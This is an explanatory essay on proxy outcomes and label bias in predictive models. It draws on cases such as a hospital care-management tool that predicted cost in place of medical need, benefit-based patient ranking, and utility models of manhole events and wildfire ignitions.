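# Proxy bias from the choice of measured outcome: how AI systems become blind to certain harms

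## How a recorded outcome comes to stand for the outcome of interest

Hospitals, police forces, employers and lenders use predictive models to decide where to send help, scrutiny or money. A predictive model is a formula that turns known facts about a person, a place or a machine into an estimate of something unknown. Engineers build most of these models by supervised learning. They gather past cases, label each with the answer they want the model to give, and run a program that searches for the formula whose outputs come closest to those answers. They then test the formula on cases left out of the search, because a formula can fit the cases it came from very well and still fail on new ones.

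Often nobody has recorded the outcome people want to know. An employer looking for good applicants, for example, has no records that label people as "good". In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, that the employer must replace "good" with one measurable property before any computing starts, such as monthly sales or length of stay in the job. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to pick, and each choice can favour different applicants.

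### Outcome, proxy, label and score

The outcome of interest, Y*, is what the decision-maker cares about, such as illness, offending, danger or skill at a job. It is often hard or impossible to observe. The proxy outcome, Y, is a recorded quantity that the builders use in its place, such as a bill, an arrest, a logged breakdown or a manager's rating. A case's label is its value of Y. The model's output is the score, R, usually an estimate of the chance that Y will occur. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* and Y in this way, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses Y for the outcome of interest and Ỹ for the proxy.

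Operationalisation turns an idea into something measurable. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, gives the example of a firm that chooses past salary as its measure of "employee quality", then defines past salary as the average over the last three years. Each step sounds reasonable, but existing pay gaps between men and women, or between racial groups, then appear as differences in employee quality.

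The builders have therefore made two models, although they may think they have made one. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish a measurement model, which links Y* to the available records, from a prediction model, which estimates the result from the inputs. Engineers can test the prediction model on held-out cases, but not the measurement model, because Y* appears nowhere in the data. A team that takes a database column as its target has still adopted a measurement model, which assumes that Y equals Y*.

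Liu and colleagues point out that institutions gather most of their data for administration, and that much of a hospital's data exists to support insurance billing, which is how medical costs came to stand for medical need. They see this kind of substitution as a natural result of how institutions produce data and warn against dismissing it as a beginner's mistake. Label bias occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest differs systematically between groups or kinds of case.

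A proxy outcome is easy to confuse with a proxy feature, which is an input that stands in for a protected trait such as race or sex. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon workers would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Distance can also reveal race, because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, and Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv stopped considering it. Distance was a proxy feature, and removing it does not change the labels, which still record when workers quit. An employer that cares about good work but records only who stays has the same gap between Y and Y* whether or not the model uses distance.

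### From target variables to measurement

Barocas and Selbst (2014) brought these questions into discrimination law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay published in the *California Law Review* in 2016. They argued that a model can disadvantage a protected group without anyone intending it, because its data reflect earlier prejudice or contain flaws. They also saw little help in American employment law, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts future employment outcomes, and data mining is a method for finding such correlations.

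Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, drew out that work's implications for the choice of target. The quality an employer picks may be unevenly spread across the population, it may be harder to predict for some groups, or the records may measure it less accurately for some groups. They call the last problem "particularly pernicious" because the cases held back for testing usually get their labels by the same process as the training cases. If that process overlooks part of a group in the training data, it overlooks the same part in the test data. The reported accuracy measures how well the model predicts the label, so it does not reveal these mistakes.

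The same paper describes in detail how one team chose a target. One of its authors spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold them to dealers as leads. Its managers wanted better "quality" leads, and after some debate they defined quality as whether a dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their approval decisions, so the team used credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. People in the market generally believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, which included scores on both sides of the cutoff, and the models classified them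 little better than chance. The company halted the project.

By then a credit score stood for a dealer's decision, which stood for the chance of a loan, which stood for quality. The substitutions also changed who would gain. A model of dealers' past decisions would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to lend, and would have repeated whatever biases those dealers had. The 500 cutoff would have dropped everyone below it, including the kind of customer dealers had sometimes financed, but it might also have brought dealers people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas decline to call either version fairer in general. The team never explicitly debated the ethics of the system, and available data, cost and business demands did far more to determine its design.

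*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists build target variables, found that they often acknowledged their targets were imperfect. They tinkered with the data at hand until the target seemed good enough, weighing its validity against predictive performance, simplicity, portability and the resources it would need. A held-back test set measures predictive performance but not the target's validity.

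Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, judge measured outcomes with concepts from the social sciences, where researchers have long tried to measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence or social class. Social scientists call these things constructs. They ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing has changed, and how well it captures the construct, which they call construct validity. Many American school districts, for example, rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability does not change that much in a year, so the measure is unreliable.

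Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Face validity means only that the measure looks plausible. Content validity means that it covers the whole idea and nothing else. Income, for example, is a poor measure of social position for an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other, already trusted measures of the same idea. The teacher Sarah Wysocki, for example, received a low score for her teaching although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all rated her highly. A measure lacks discriminant validity if it tracks something it should not. It has predictive validity if it relates as expected to facts that were not used to build it, as height relates to weight. Hypothesis validity is similar, but the measure should fit established theories rather than single facts. Consequential validity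 concerns the effects of using the measure, such as teachers drilling their classes for the test because their jobs depend on the score.

Two tools that share a faulty record will agree with each other, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement gives a false sense of security. They also treat validity as a matter of degree, so a proxy's imperfection is not by itself a reason to abandon it. The decision depends on which people have a recorded outcome that differs from the outcome of interest, and how many of them there are.

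Researchers have since extended the argument beyond administrative records. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies it to paid data labellers, whose judgements reflect their own circumstances as well as the item they are labelling. It also cites Wallach and colleagues (2025), who treat the evaluation of generative AI as the same kind of measurement problem.

### Four routes from event to missing label

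A harm can fail to reach the labels in four main ways, and one system may suffer from several of them.

The most familiar problem is uneven recording. The record covers the right kind of event, but the share of real events that enter it, called the reporting rate, is higher in some groups or places than in others. If police patrol one district nightly and another once a week, they will log more offences in the first, even if both districts have the same number.

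A harm may also fall outside the definition of the proxy outcome. An employer who defines a good salesperson by sales figures does not count the customers that salesperson misled. Such a harm is a hidden outcome, and keeping better records under the same definition will not capture it.

In other cases, an earlier decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and a mechanic who replaces a worn part never learns when it would have failed. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are available only for the cases that an earlier decision let through, and "censoring" when observation stops before the outcome can occur. Guerdan and colleagues add that the decision may have changed the outcome, as a treatment changes a patient's health, and that past decision-makers may have let some groups through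 more often than others or acted on information the model lacks. These problems do not arise when the decision has no influence on the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues note that laboratory studies of people working with AI often use tasks where this is true, such as estimating the nutrition in a meal, but that most real deployments do not involve such tasks.

Finally, an institution may use its own decisions as the outcome. A model trained on a firm's past hiring decisions predicts whom the firm would have hired. The label contains no independent evidence about the applicant, and if the old decisions were prejudiced, the model's predictions count as correct when they reproduce that prejudice.

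### How a model can be right about the record and wrong about the harm

Auditors often check a model for calibration, which is agreement between the predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome among people given that risk. If the model gives a thousand people a risk of 20 per cent, about 200 of them should turn out to have the outcome. To compare two groups, an auditor checks whether people with the same score have the same rate in both:

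E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]

E stands for the average, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the share of people who have it. Because this equation contains only the recorded outcome, a model can satisfy it at every score while E[Y* | R] differs between the groups.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine that a model predicts the proxy outcome perfectly and ask what concerns remain. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who were harmed. Officials record 180 of the harmed people in group A and 100 in group B, and never record a harm that did not happen. The model flags exactly the people they recorded.

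| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmed people (Y* = 1) | 200 | 200 |
| Harmed people on the record (Y = 1) | 180 | 100 |
| Reporting rate | 90% | 50% |
| People the model flags | 180 | 100 |
| Model's errors against the record | 0 | 0 |
| Harmed people the model misses | 20 | 100 |
| Harmed share of those it does not flag | 2.4% | 11.1% |

Measured against the recorded outcome Y, the model has no false alarms or misses in either group, and its calibration is exact. It therefore passes every test of accuracy or equal treatment that uses Y, but it fails to flag a tenth of the harmed people in group A and half of those in group B. An agency that divided its budget in proportion to the number of people flagged would give group A 64 per cent of the money, although only half of the harm occurs in that group.

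The same problem arises when the model predicts the record imperfectly. Suppose the model gives graded scores that are well calibrated to the record in each group, and a harmed person's chance of entering the record depends only on their group. The recorded rate at any score is then the true rate multiplied by the group's reporting rate, so the true rate is the score divided by 0.9 in group A and by 0.5 in group B. Among people with a score of 0.18, 20 per cent are harmed in group A and 36 per cent in group B. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a related result for models that score applications. It measures bias by changing the signs of an applicant's gender, such as the name and the pronouns in reference letters, and comparing the scores. By this measure, the bias of a model that perfectly estimates a biased label equals the bias it would have with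 the true label plus a term proportional to the bias in the labels.

If officials had recorded half of the harm in both groups, the model would have understated everyone's risk but still treated the groups alike. A proxy like that may be good enough for deciding who comes first in a queue. Evenly spread error still causes problems, though. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* cites a result by Gruber and colleagues (2023) that training on error-prone labels produces systematic bias even when the individual errors follow no pattern.

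A fairness rule, such as equal error rates, can fail to repair the model when the rule is applied to the biased record. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested such rules in a simulation of lending in which the recorded outcome depended on the group but the true outcome did not. Nearly every fairness constraint failed for this reason, but withholding group membership from the model worked. In the two-group example, a model with no information about individuals would score all 2,000 people at 0.14, the overall recorded rate, and so would treat two equally harmed groups equally. An auditor with only the record would fault that model, since 0.14 looks too low for group A and too high for group B. Withholding group membership depends on the simulation's assumption that nothing except the faulty record varies with the group. In real data, postcodes and job histories often reveal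 the group, and a model can then use them to reproduce the recorded gap.

Suppose a second harm, which nobody records, strikes 50 more people in each group, none of whom suffered the recorded harm. They all have the label zero, so the model that predicts the record perfectly gives them the lowest possible score. It now misses 70 of 250 harmed people in group A and 150 of 250 in group B. Training gives the unrecorded harm no weight. If it struck 500 people in each group instead of 50, the training program would still find the same formula and report the same accuracy, because it penalises a formula only for the distance between R and Y, and the second harm changes neither. A less perfect model may flag some of these people by chance, because they resemble those with the recorded harm. But if an action reduces the recorded harm and increases the unrecorded one, the agency's figures can improve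 while people fare worse.

Comparing the groups will not expose this second kind of failure. Suppose officials fix their record-keeping and log all 200 cases of the first harm in both groups. The gap between the groups disappears and an audit for bias finds nothing, but the model still misses 50 people in each. To find them, someone has to ask what the definition of Y leaves out and look for it outside the record. Liu and colleagues distinguish outcomes such as detailed health needs, which could be measured if not for practical barriers, from outcomes such as the true amount of crime, which are fundamentally unobservable. Investigators can collect the missing measurement in the first case and count the people the model missed, but in the second any estimate of that number rests partly on assumptions about how the record was produced.

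## Health care: predicting cost in place of need

American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Nurses keep in close touch with these patients, help coordinate their treatment and offer them extra primary care appointments. The staff are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one of the most widely used tools gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients. The tool predicted medical costs, which were lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients.

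### How the score chose patients

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital. They could see the tool's inputs, scores and label, and link each score to the patient's medical records. Outsiders rarely get this much access, because most commercial algorithms are proprietary. The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. All had insurance.

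The tool used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background information and asked them to consider whether the programme would help.

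The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, but no database records how much a patient would benefit. Health systems generally assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and the tool's developers measured need by cost. Cost was therefore a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit. CarCorp's credit scores involved a similar chain of proxies.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

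The researchers found that Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor with only the insurance claims would have concluded that the tool was well calibrated.

The researchers then kept the same scores and compared the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. With C for cost, H for the number of conditions and R for the score, the two checks came out as follows:

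E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Diagnoses also depend on what someone records, so the researchers looked at blood tests and blood pressure readings too. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier long-term studies, the researchers calculated that this gap implies a 30 per cent difference in the death rate. The programme might have distorted these comparisons by improving enrolled patients' health, but the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect.

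Both results can hold because Black patients generated less spending than White patients at the same level of health. The average gap was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. This gap does not appear in the overall averages, where Black patients cost more, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but also had more active conditions, 1.9 against 1.2.

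Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap in spending, since every patient was insured. The researchers suggest that distance, transport, work and child care keep poorer patients from using the care their insurance covers. They also point to discrimination and to mistrust between patients and doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they were assigned a Black doctor. The researchers do not estimate how much each cause contributes.

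Leaving race out of the inputs worked in the lending simulation but not here, because this tool's inputs included past costs, which already reflected the lower spending on Black patients. More accurate predictions would not have helped either, because a perfect forecast of cost would reproduce the spending gap.

### How many patients the label displaced

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the patients whom the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

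The swaps relied on the conditions patients had that year, which a hospital choosing patients in advance would not know. The researchers therefore also trained three new models to see what a practical change of label would do. All three used the same method and excluded race, but one predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows results for the top-scoring 3 per cent of patients held back for testing. The middle columns give this group's share of all costs or conditions.

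| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' predictive performance as similar, although the top group chosen by the chronic conditions model accounts for a share of total costs about a quarter smaller than that of the group chosen by the cost model. The Black share of the top group is nearly twice as high with the chronic conditions model as with the cost model. A developer who compared the three models only on accuracy would have little reason to expect so large a difference.

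A tool is not better merely because it selects a higher share of Black patients. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, give the example of lung cancer screening. Guidance recommends a scan if a person's risk is above 2 per cent, the point at which the expected benefits exceed the harms. Screening every group at the same rate as White people would mean scanning Asian and Hispanic people with a risk of only 1.2 per cent and turning away Black people with a risk of 2.5 per cent, which would leave some members of all three groups worse off. The cost label is objectionable because it led the tool to pass over sicker patients in favour of healthier ones, and the change in the share of Black patients helps to show how often this happened.

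Doctors could have corrected the score, since they knew more about their patients than the tool did. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

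### Is cost the wrong target?

Saving money is one of the programme's aims, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. It was also the usual choice, and the Society of Actuaries' review of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

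However, total cost was a poor label even for a hospital that only wanted to save money. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants savings should therefore care more about avoidable costs than total costs. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs would lower the share of avoidable costs in the top group only from 18.7 to 18.2 per cent. Predicting avoidable costs directly would raise that share to 21.5 per cent and put forward about 50 per cent more Black patients than the total cost label.

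A count of chronic conditions is also flawed, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Coots and colleagues warn that a diabetes model trained only on doctors' diagnoses could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with testing: a database may record an untested patient as healthy. If Black patients in the hospital's data had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the true health gap was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still understate Black patients' need. Physical measurements can be biased too. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, read too high in Black patients. They miss dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as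 often in Black patients as in White patients, according to *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (Nakagomi, 2026).

A health measure can also leave out a whole illness. Coots and colleagues give the example of the Framingham Risk Score, which doctors used when deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. It predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, so it missed the risk to patients who were likely to develop only heart failure. Heart failure was more common among Black people than in other groups. An expanded version of the score included it, but the later and widely debated pooled cohort equations left it out again. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include it.

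### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify the patients whom a programme can help most. A comatose patient on a ventilator is very ill and expensive to treat, but a care manager can do little until the patient improves. Someone who has just started taking insulin may be much healthier but gain more from a little help at the right time. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) compared ranking patients by risk with ranking them by predicted benefit.

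They studied 9,266 patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. All the patients were in the top 30 per cent for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. From May to August 2024, every clinic contacted them in order of that risk. In September one group of clinics, with 4,694 of the patients, switched to ranking by benefit. The other clinics, with 4,572 patients, continued as before. The new model used records of earlier outreach to estimate how many acute visits (emergency visits and hospital stays) a patient would have with and without the programme. If V is the number of acute visits and x is what the model knows about the patient, the predicted benefit is:

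B(x) = E[V | x, no care management] − E[V | x, care management]

The staff who contacted patients did not know which method had produced their lists. The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only 20.4 per cent. Ranking by risk gave priority to people with many chronic conditions and frequent past hospital use, while ranking by benefit gave priority to people with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses, denied prescriptions or recent trouble affording food.

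After the switch, the clinics that ranked by benefit had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected from the comparison, a reduction of about half. A member-month is one patient enrolled for one month. The estimated reductions were 64.7 for Black patients, 82.4 for Hispanic patients and 106.1 for White patients. Sheth and colleagues found no difference in effect by race, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for Black patients ran from 15 to 114, too wide to establish that they gained as much as White patients.

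There is reason to be cautious about the size of the overall effect. Sheth and colleagues did not assign clinics at random. The health system and Waymark, the company that provided the care management, chose which clinics would switch, partly based on which were ready. The analysis adjusted for recorded differences between patients and for stable differences between clinics, but something else may have changed at one group of clinics during the autumn. By the study's calculation, an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both the choice of clinics and the outcome by a ratio of 1.5, a fairly low threshold. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark and hold stock options in it.

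The study's figures are also hard to reconcile. About 31 per cent of patients took part in the programme, and the estimated reduction among them was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months. If the other patients gained nothing, the reduction across all patients should have been about 64, but the estimate was 92. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference, but a change unrelated to the outreach could also have contributed.

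Ranking by benefit still depends on what the builders count. Both lists began with the same 30 per cent of patients, so neither could include anyone the risk model had overlooked. The benefit model also gave no weight to improvements, such as less pain, that did not prevent an acute visit. Other measures of benefit can work against groups that are already worse off. Coots and colleagues report a concern about models that rank people for lung cancer screening by the years of life a scan would save. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so such a model may predict less benefit for them.

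Ranking patients by illness also reflects different priorities from ranking them by benefit. When the label is based on chronic conditions, help goes to the sickest patients, while Sheth and colleagues' model often favours people who are less ill but easier to help. Coots and colleagues would judge an algorithm by how its decisions affect people, which supports measuring benefit. A hospital would still have to decide how much extra weight to give a sicker patient who is likely to gain less.

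### Would ordinary validation have caught it?

Two articles published in 2026 disagree about whether standard checks could have revealed the problem. Adebamowo and colleagues argue that the model would have passed an ordinary evaluation of construct or predictive validity, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much health care people use. They want ethics committees and journals to also assess "representational veracity", meaning whether the data represent people and their conditions truthfully enough for the proposed use. Reviewers would ask, for example, whether a proxy tracks the intended concept in every population where the model will operate, and whether it might reflect access to care instead.

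Nakagomi argues that the developer and the hospital would have seen that cost understated Black patients' need if they had linked insurance claims to medical records and compared calibration across racial groups. In Nakagomi's view, these methods were already familiar, and the only thing missing was an institution that required someone to use them.

The 2019 results support Nakagomi on the main point. The tool did pass validation against cost, as Adebamowo and colleagues say, but they describe a test of cost as a measure of health care use. Jacobs and Wallach's account of construct validity would have required the developers to test cost as a measure of need. Cost would have failed that test because it disagreed with diagnoses and blood tests and varied with access to care. The existing concepts were sufficient, provided that somebody had named need as the outcome and obtained the medical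 records. Adebamowo and colleagues are right that performance tests do not force anyone to do this. Researchers have since turned the comparison between cost and need into a general audit procedure.

Nakagomi also warns that the error could grow over time. Patients the tool passes over receive less care, so they may cost less, and a model retrained on those costs would continue to score them low. Nakagomi presents the wider framework as a source of hypotheses, however, and these patients' scores could instead rise, because a patient who misses preventive care may later need an expensive emergency admission.

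### What changed after 2019

The 2019 paper did not name the tool, but press coverage, including PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a future version, but the paper does not report its use in hospitals.

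Optum publicly disputed the study, calling its conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. But at the hospital in the study, the additional information and doctors' judgement had raised the Black share of enrolled patients by less than one percentage point. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, thought it inconceivable that other companies' algorithms were free of the problem, according to PBS. Eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American.

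On 25 October 2019 New York's health and financial services departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. They called the results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. They told the company to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

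In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Its § 92.210 forbids hospitals and insurers to discriminate through tools that support decisions about patient care, including the allocation of resources. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, as the HHS Office for Civil Rights explains in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). This duty would cover the tool in the 2019 study because it used age and sex, but a hospital checking its inputs for race would not have found it. The bias came from the label, the outcome the tool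 was trained to predict, and the duty does not mention labels. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs are.

That provision remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, but § 92.210 is not on the list of affected provisions that HHS published in the Federal Register (2026). In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but as evidence of intentional discrimination. This weakens Title VI as a remedy for label bias, which is often unintended. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The Milbank Memorial Fund's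 *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* says Section 1557 also follows a disparate-impact model, so § 92.210 may still cover unintended discrimination, though HHS did not settle the question in either of its 2026 announcements.

Hospitals and insurers still use the older way of choosing patients. Sheth and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Medicaid programmes typically select patients with scores that predict future cost, emergency visits or hospital stays. Scores that predict emergency visits or hospital stays resemble the score trained on avoidable cost in the 2019 experiment. That score selected more Black patients than the one trained on total cost, but fewer than the one trained on chronic conditions.

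## Electricity networks: recorded faults and reportable fires in place of danger

Electricity companies own more equipment than their crews can inspect or repair in a year. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, had about 25,000 miles of local power lines in areas of high fire danger in 2020. Its most thorough tree-clearing programme could cover about 1,800 miles a year, so covering all 25,000 would have taken almost 14 years. Companies in this position use predictive maintenance, estimating from past records which equipment is most likely to fail and sending crews there first.

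The outcome of interest is danger, meaning how likely a piece of equipment is to hurt someone and how badly. The hospital in the previous section had cost data for every patient, but a utility has records of harm for very few of its manholes or power lines. Those records depend on who noticed an event and what the rules required people to log.

### Trouble tickets in New York

Con Edison's cables run under the streets of New York, and a damaged cable can make a manhole smoke, burn or explode. *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (Rudin, Passonneau and colleagues, 2010) describes how a team from Columbia University and the company ranked Manhattan's manholes by their vulnerability to such events. The team relied mainly on more than 61,000 "trouble tickets", which dispatchers had typed while dealing with reported problems. The team had to work out from this text which tickets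 described a serious event, meaning a fire, an explosion or a smoking manhole, and it used those tickets as the label.

The team tested the ranking on later events it had kept out of the training data. Those events also came from tickets, so the test had the same gaps as the training data. If nobody reported a smoking manhole, there was no ticket and the manhole counted as trouble-free. An explosion on a Manhattan street is unlikely to go unreported, but light smoke at night is easier to miss.

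### Which fires counted in California

PG&E's equipment has started several of California's catastrophic wildfires. The company's *2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Overview* (2021), an internal document in the files of the federal district court for Northern California, describes the model PG&E used to plan its 2021 tree clearing and line strengthening. It describes the choice of label in detail but does not link any particular fire to that choice.

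The model learned from ignitions that PG&E had to report to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. A fire was reportable if it spread by itself through something other than electrical or communications equipment, travelled more than one metre from its starting point, and was known to the utility. Fires that damaged PG&E's equipment but started some other way did not count.

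This rule leaves out a transformer that burns without setting anything else alight, a spark that dies in wet grass, and any fire PG&E never hears about. The first two may be near misses, since the same fault on a dry, windy day could start a large fire. Under the rule, a burnt patch of grass two metres wide also gets the same label as a fire that destroys a town.

PG&E's training data included only fires from 2015 to 2018 that began between June and November in districts the regulator classes as having an elevated or extreme fire threat. The company trained one model on fires involving a conductor, the wire that carries the current, and another on fires that began when vegetation touched a line.

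| Reportable fires, 2015–2018 | Involving a conductor | Started by vegetation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole territory, all year | just under 850 | just under 470 |
| High-threat districts, all year | just under 300 | about 260 |
| High-threat districts, June to November | just over 240 | just over 220 |

Many of these fires appear in both columns because a falling branch often brings down a wire, so the bottom row contains only about 300 different fires. The conductor model scored about 600,000 squares of land, each 100 metres across, based on about 240 of these fires.

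Conductors were the only equipment the model covered, because PG&E did not have time to develop and test more models. PG&E chose conductors and vegetation first because they were involved in the most ignitions. A pole or transformer likely to fail and start a fire added nothing to its location's score. The model also excluded the high-voltage transmission lines that carry power over long distances.

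### Learning from a few hundred fires

PG&E borrowed a method called maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, from ecology. Ecologists use it to estimate where a species could live from a few places where people have seen it. PG&E used it to compare conditions where fires had started with conditions along the whole network. If z stands for the conditions in a square, such as tree height and dryness, the model estimates:

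P(ignition | z) = P(ignition) × f₁(z) / f(z)

Here f₁(z) is how common those conditions are at ignition sites, and f(z) is how common they are across the whole network. Suppose very tall trees stand at 30 per cent of ignition sites but 10 per cent of all sites. Based on tree height alone, a square with very tall trees would have three times the average probability of ignition. The average in the conductor model was about one ignition per 10,000 squares per fire season.

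PG&E chose MaxEnt partly because the company's records were poor. Field staff logged a fire at their device's location, and the more consistent outage records gave the location of the switch or fuse that had cut the power. Neither was necessarily where the fire began. MaxEnt can tolerate some imprecision because it compares general conditions. It also works with "presence-only" data, which record only where fires occurred, so PG&E did not need to establish that every other square had been free of fires.

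That does not protect the model from uneven reporting. If PG&E heard about most small fires beside roads but missed many in remote places, roadside conditions would be too common in f₁(z), and the model would overstate the risk near roads. PG&E considered the true number of ignitions well tracked, which is more plausible for fires that spread far than for those that barely passed one metre.

### Why PG&E stopped using outages as the label

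The company's previous model, which guided its work in 2019 and 2020, learned from power outages. Outages are far more numerous than ignitions, but they predict poorly where fires start, according to *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model* (Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2021). PG&E had hired the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) to assess the new model. E3 found that most outages happened on storm days but most ignitions did not, because winter storms bring down lines when little will burn. A model trained on outages therefore exaggerates the risk on the cool coast compared with the hot inland valleys.

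PG&E tested the models on ignitions from 2019. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random place where a fire started above a random place where none did. The old model scored about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The new conductor model scored 0.74 and the new vegetation model 0.64. Crews following the old model would have had to treat about half of the places where no fire started in order to reach half of the places where one did. With the new models, that share would have fallen to just over 20 per cent for conductors and about 30 per cent for vegetation.

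PG&E had changed the method and the data as well as the label, so these results do not show how much the label contributed. At E3's request, the company trained two MaxEnt models, one on vegetation-related outages and one on vegetation-related ignitions, and tested both on ignitions. The outage model scored 0.658 and the ignition model 0.684. Some of that small gap may be due to chance, because there were so few fires. Much of the improvement over the old model probably came from the new method and better data.

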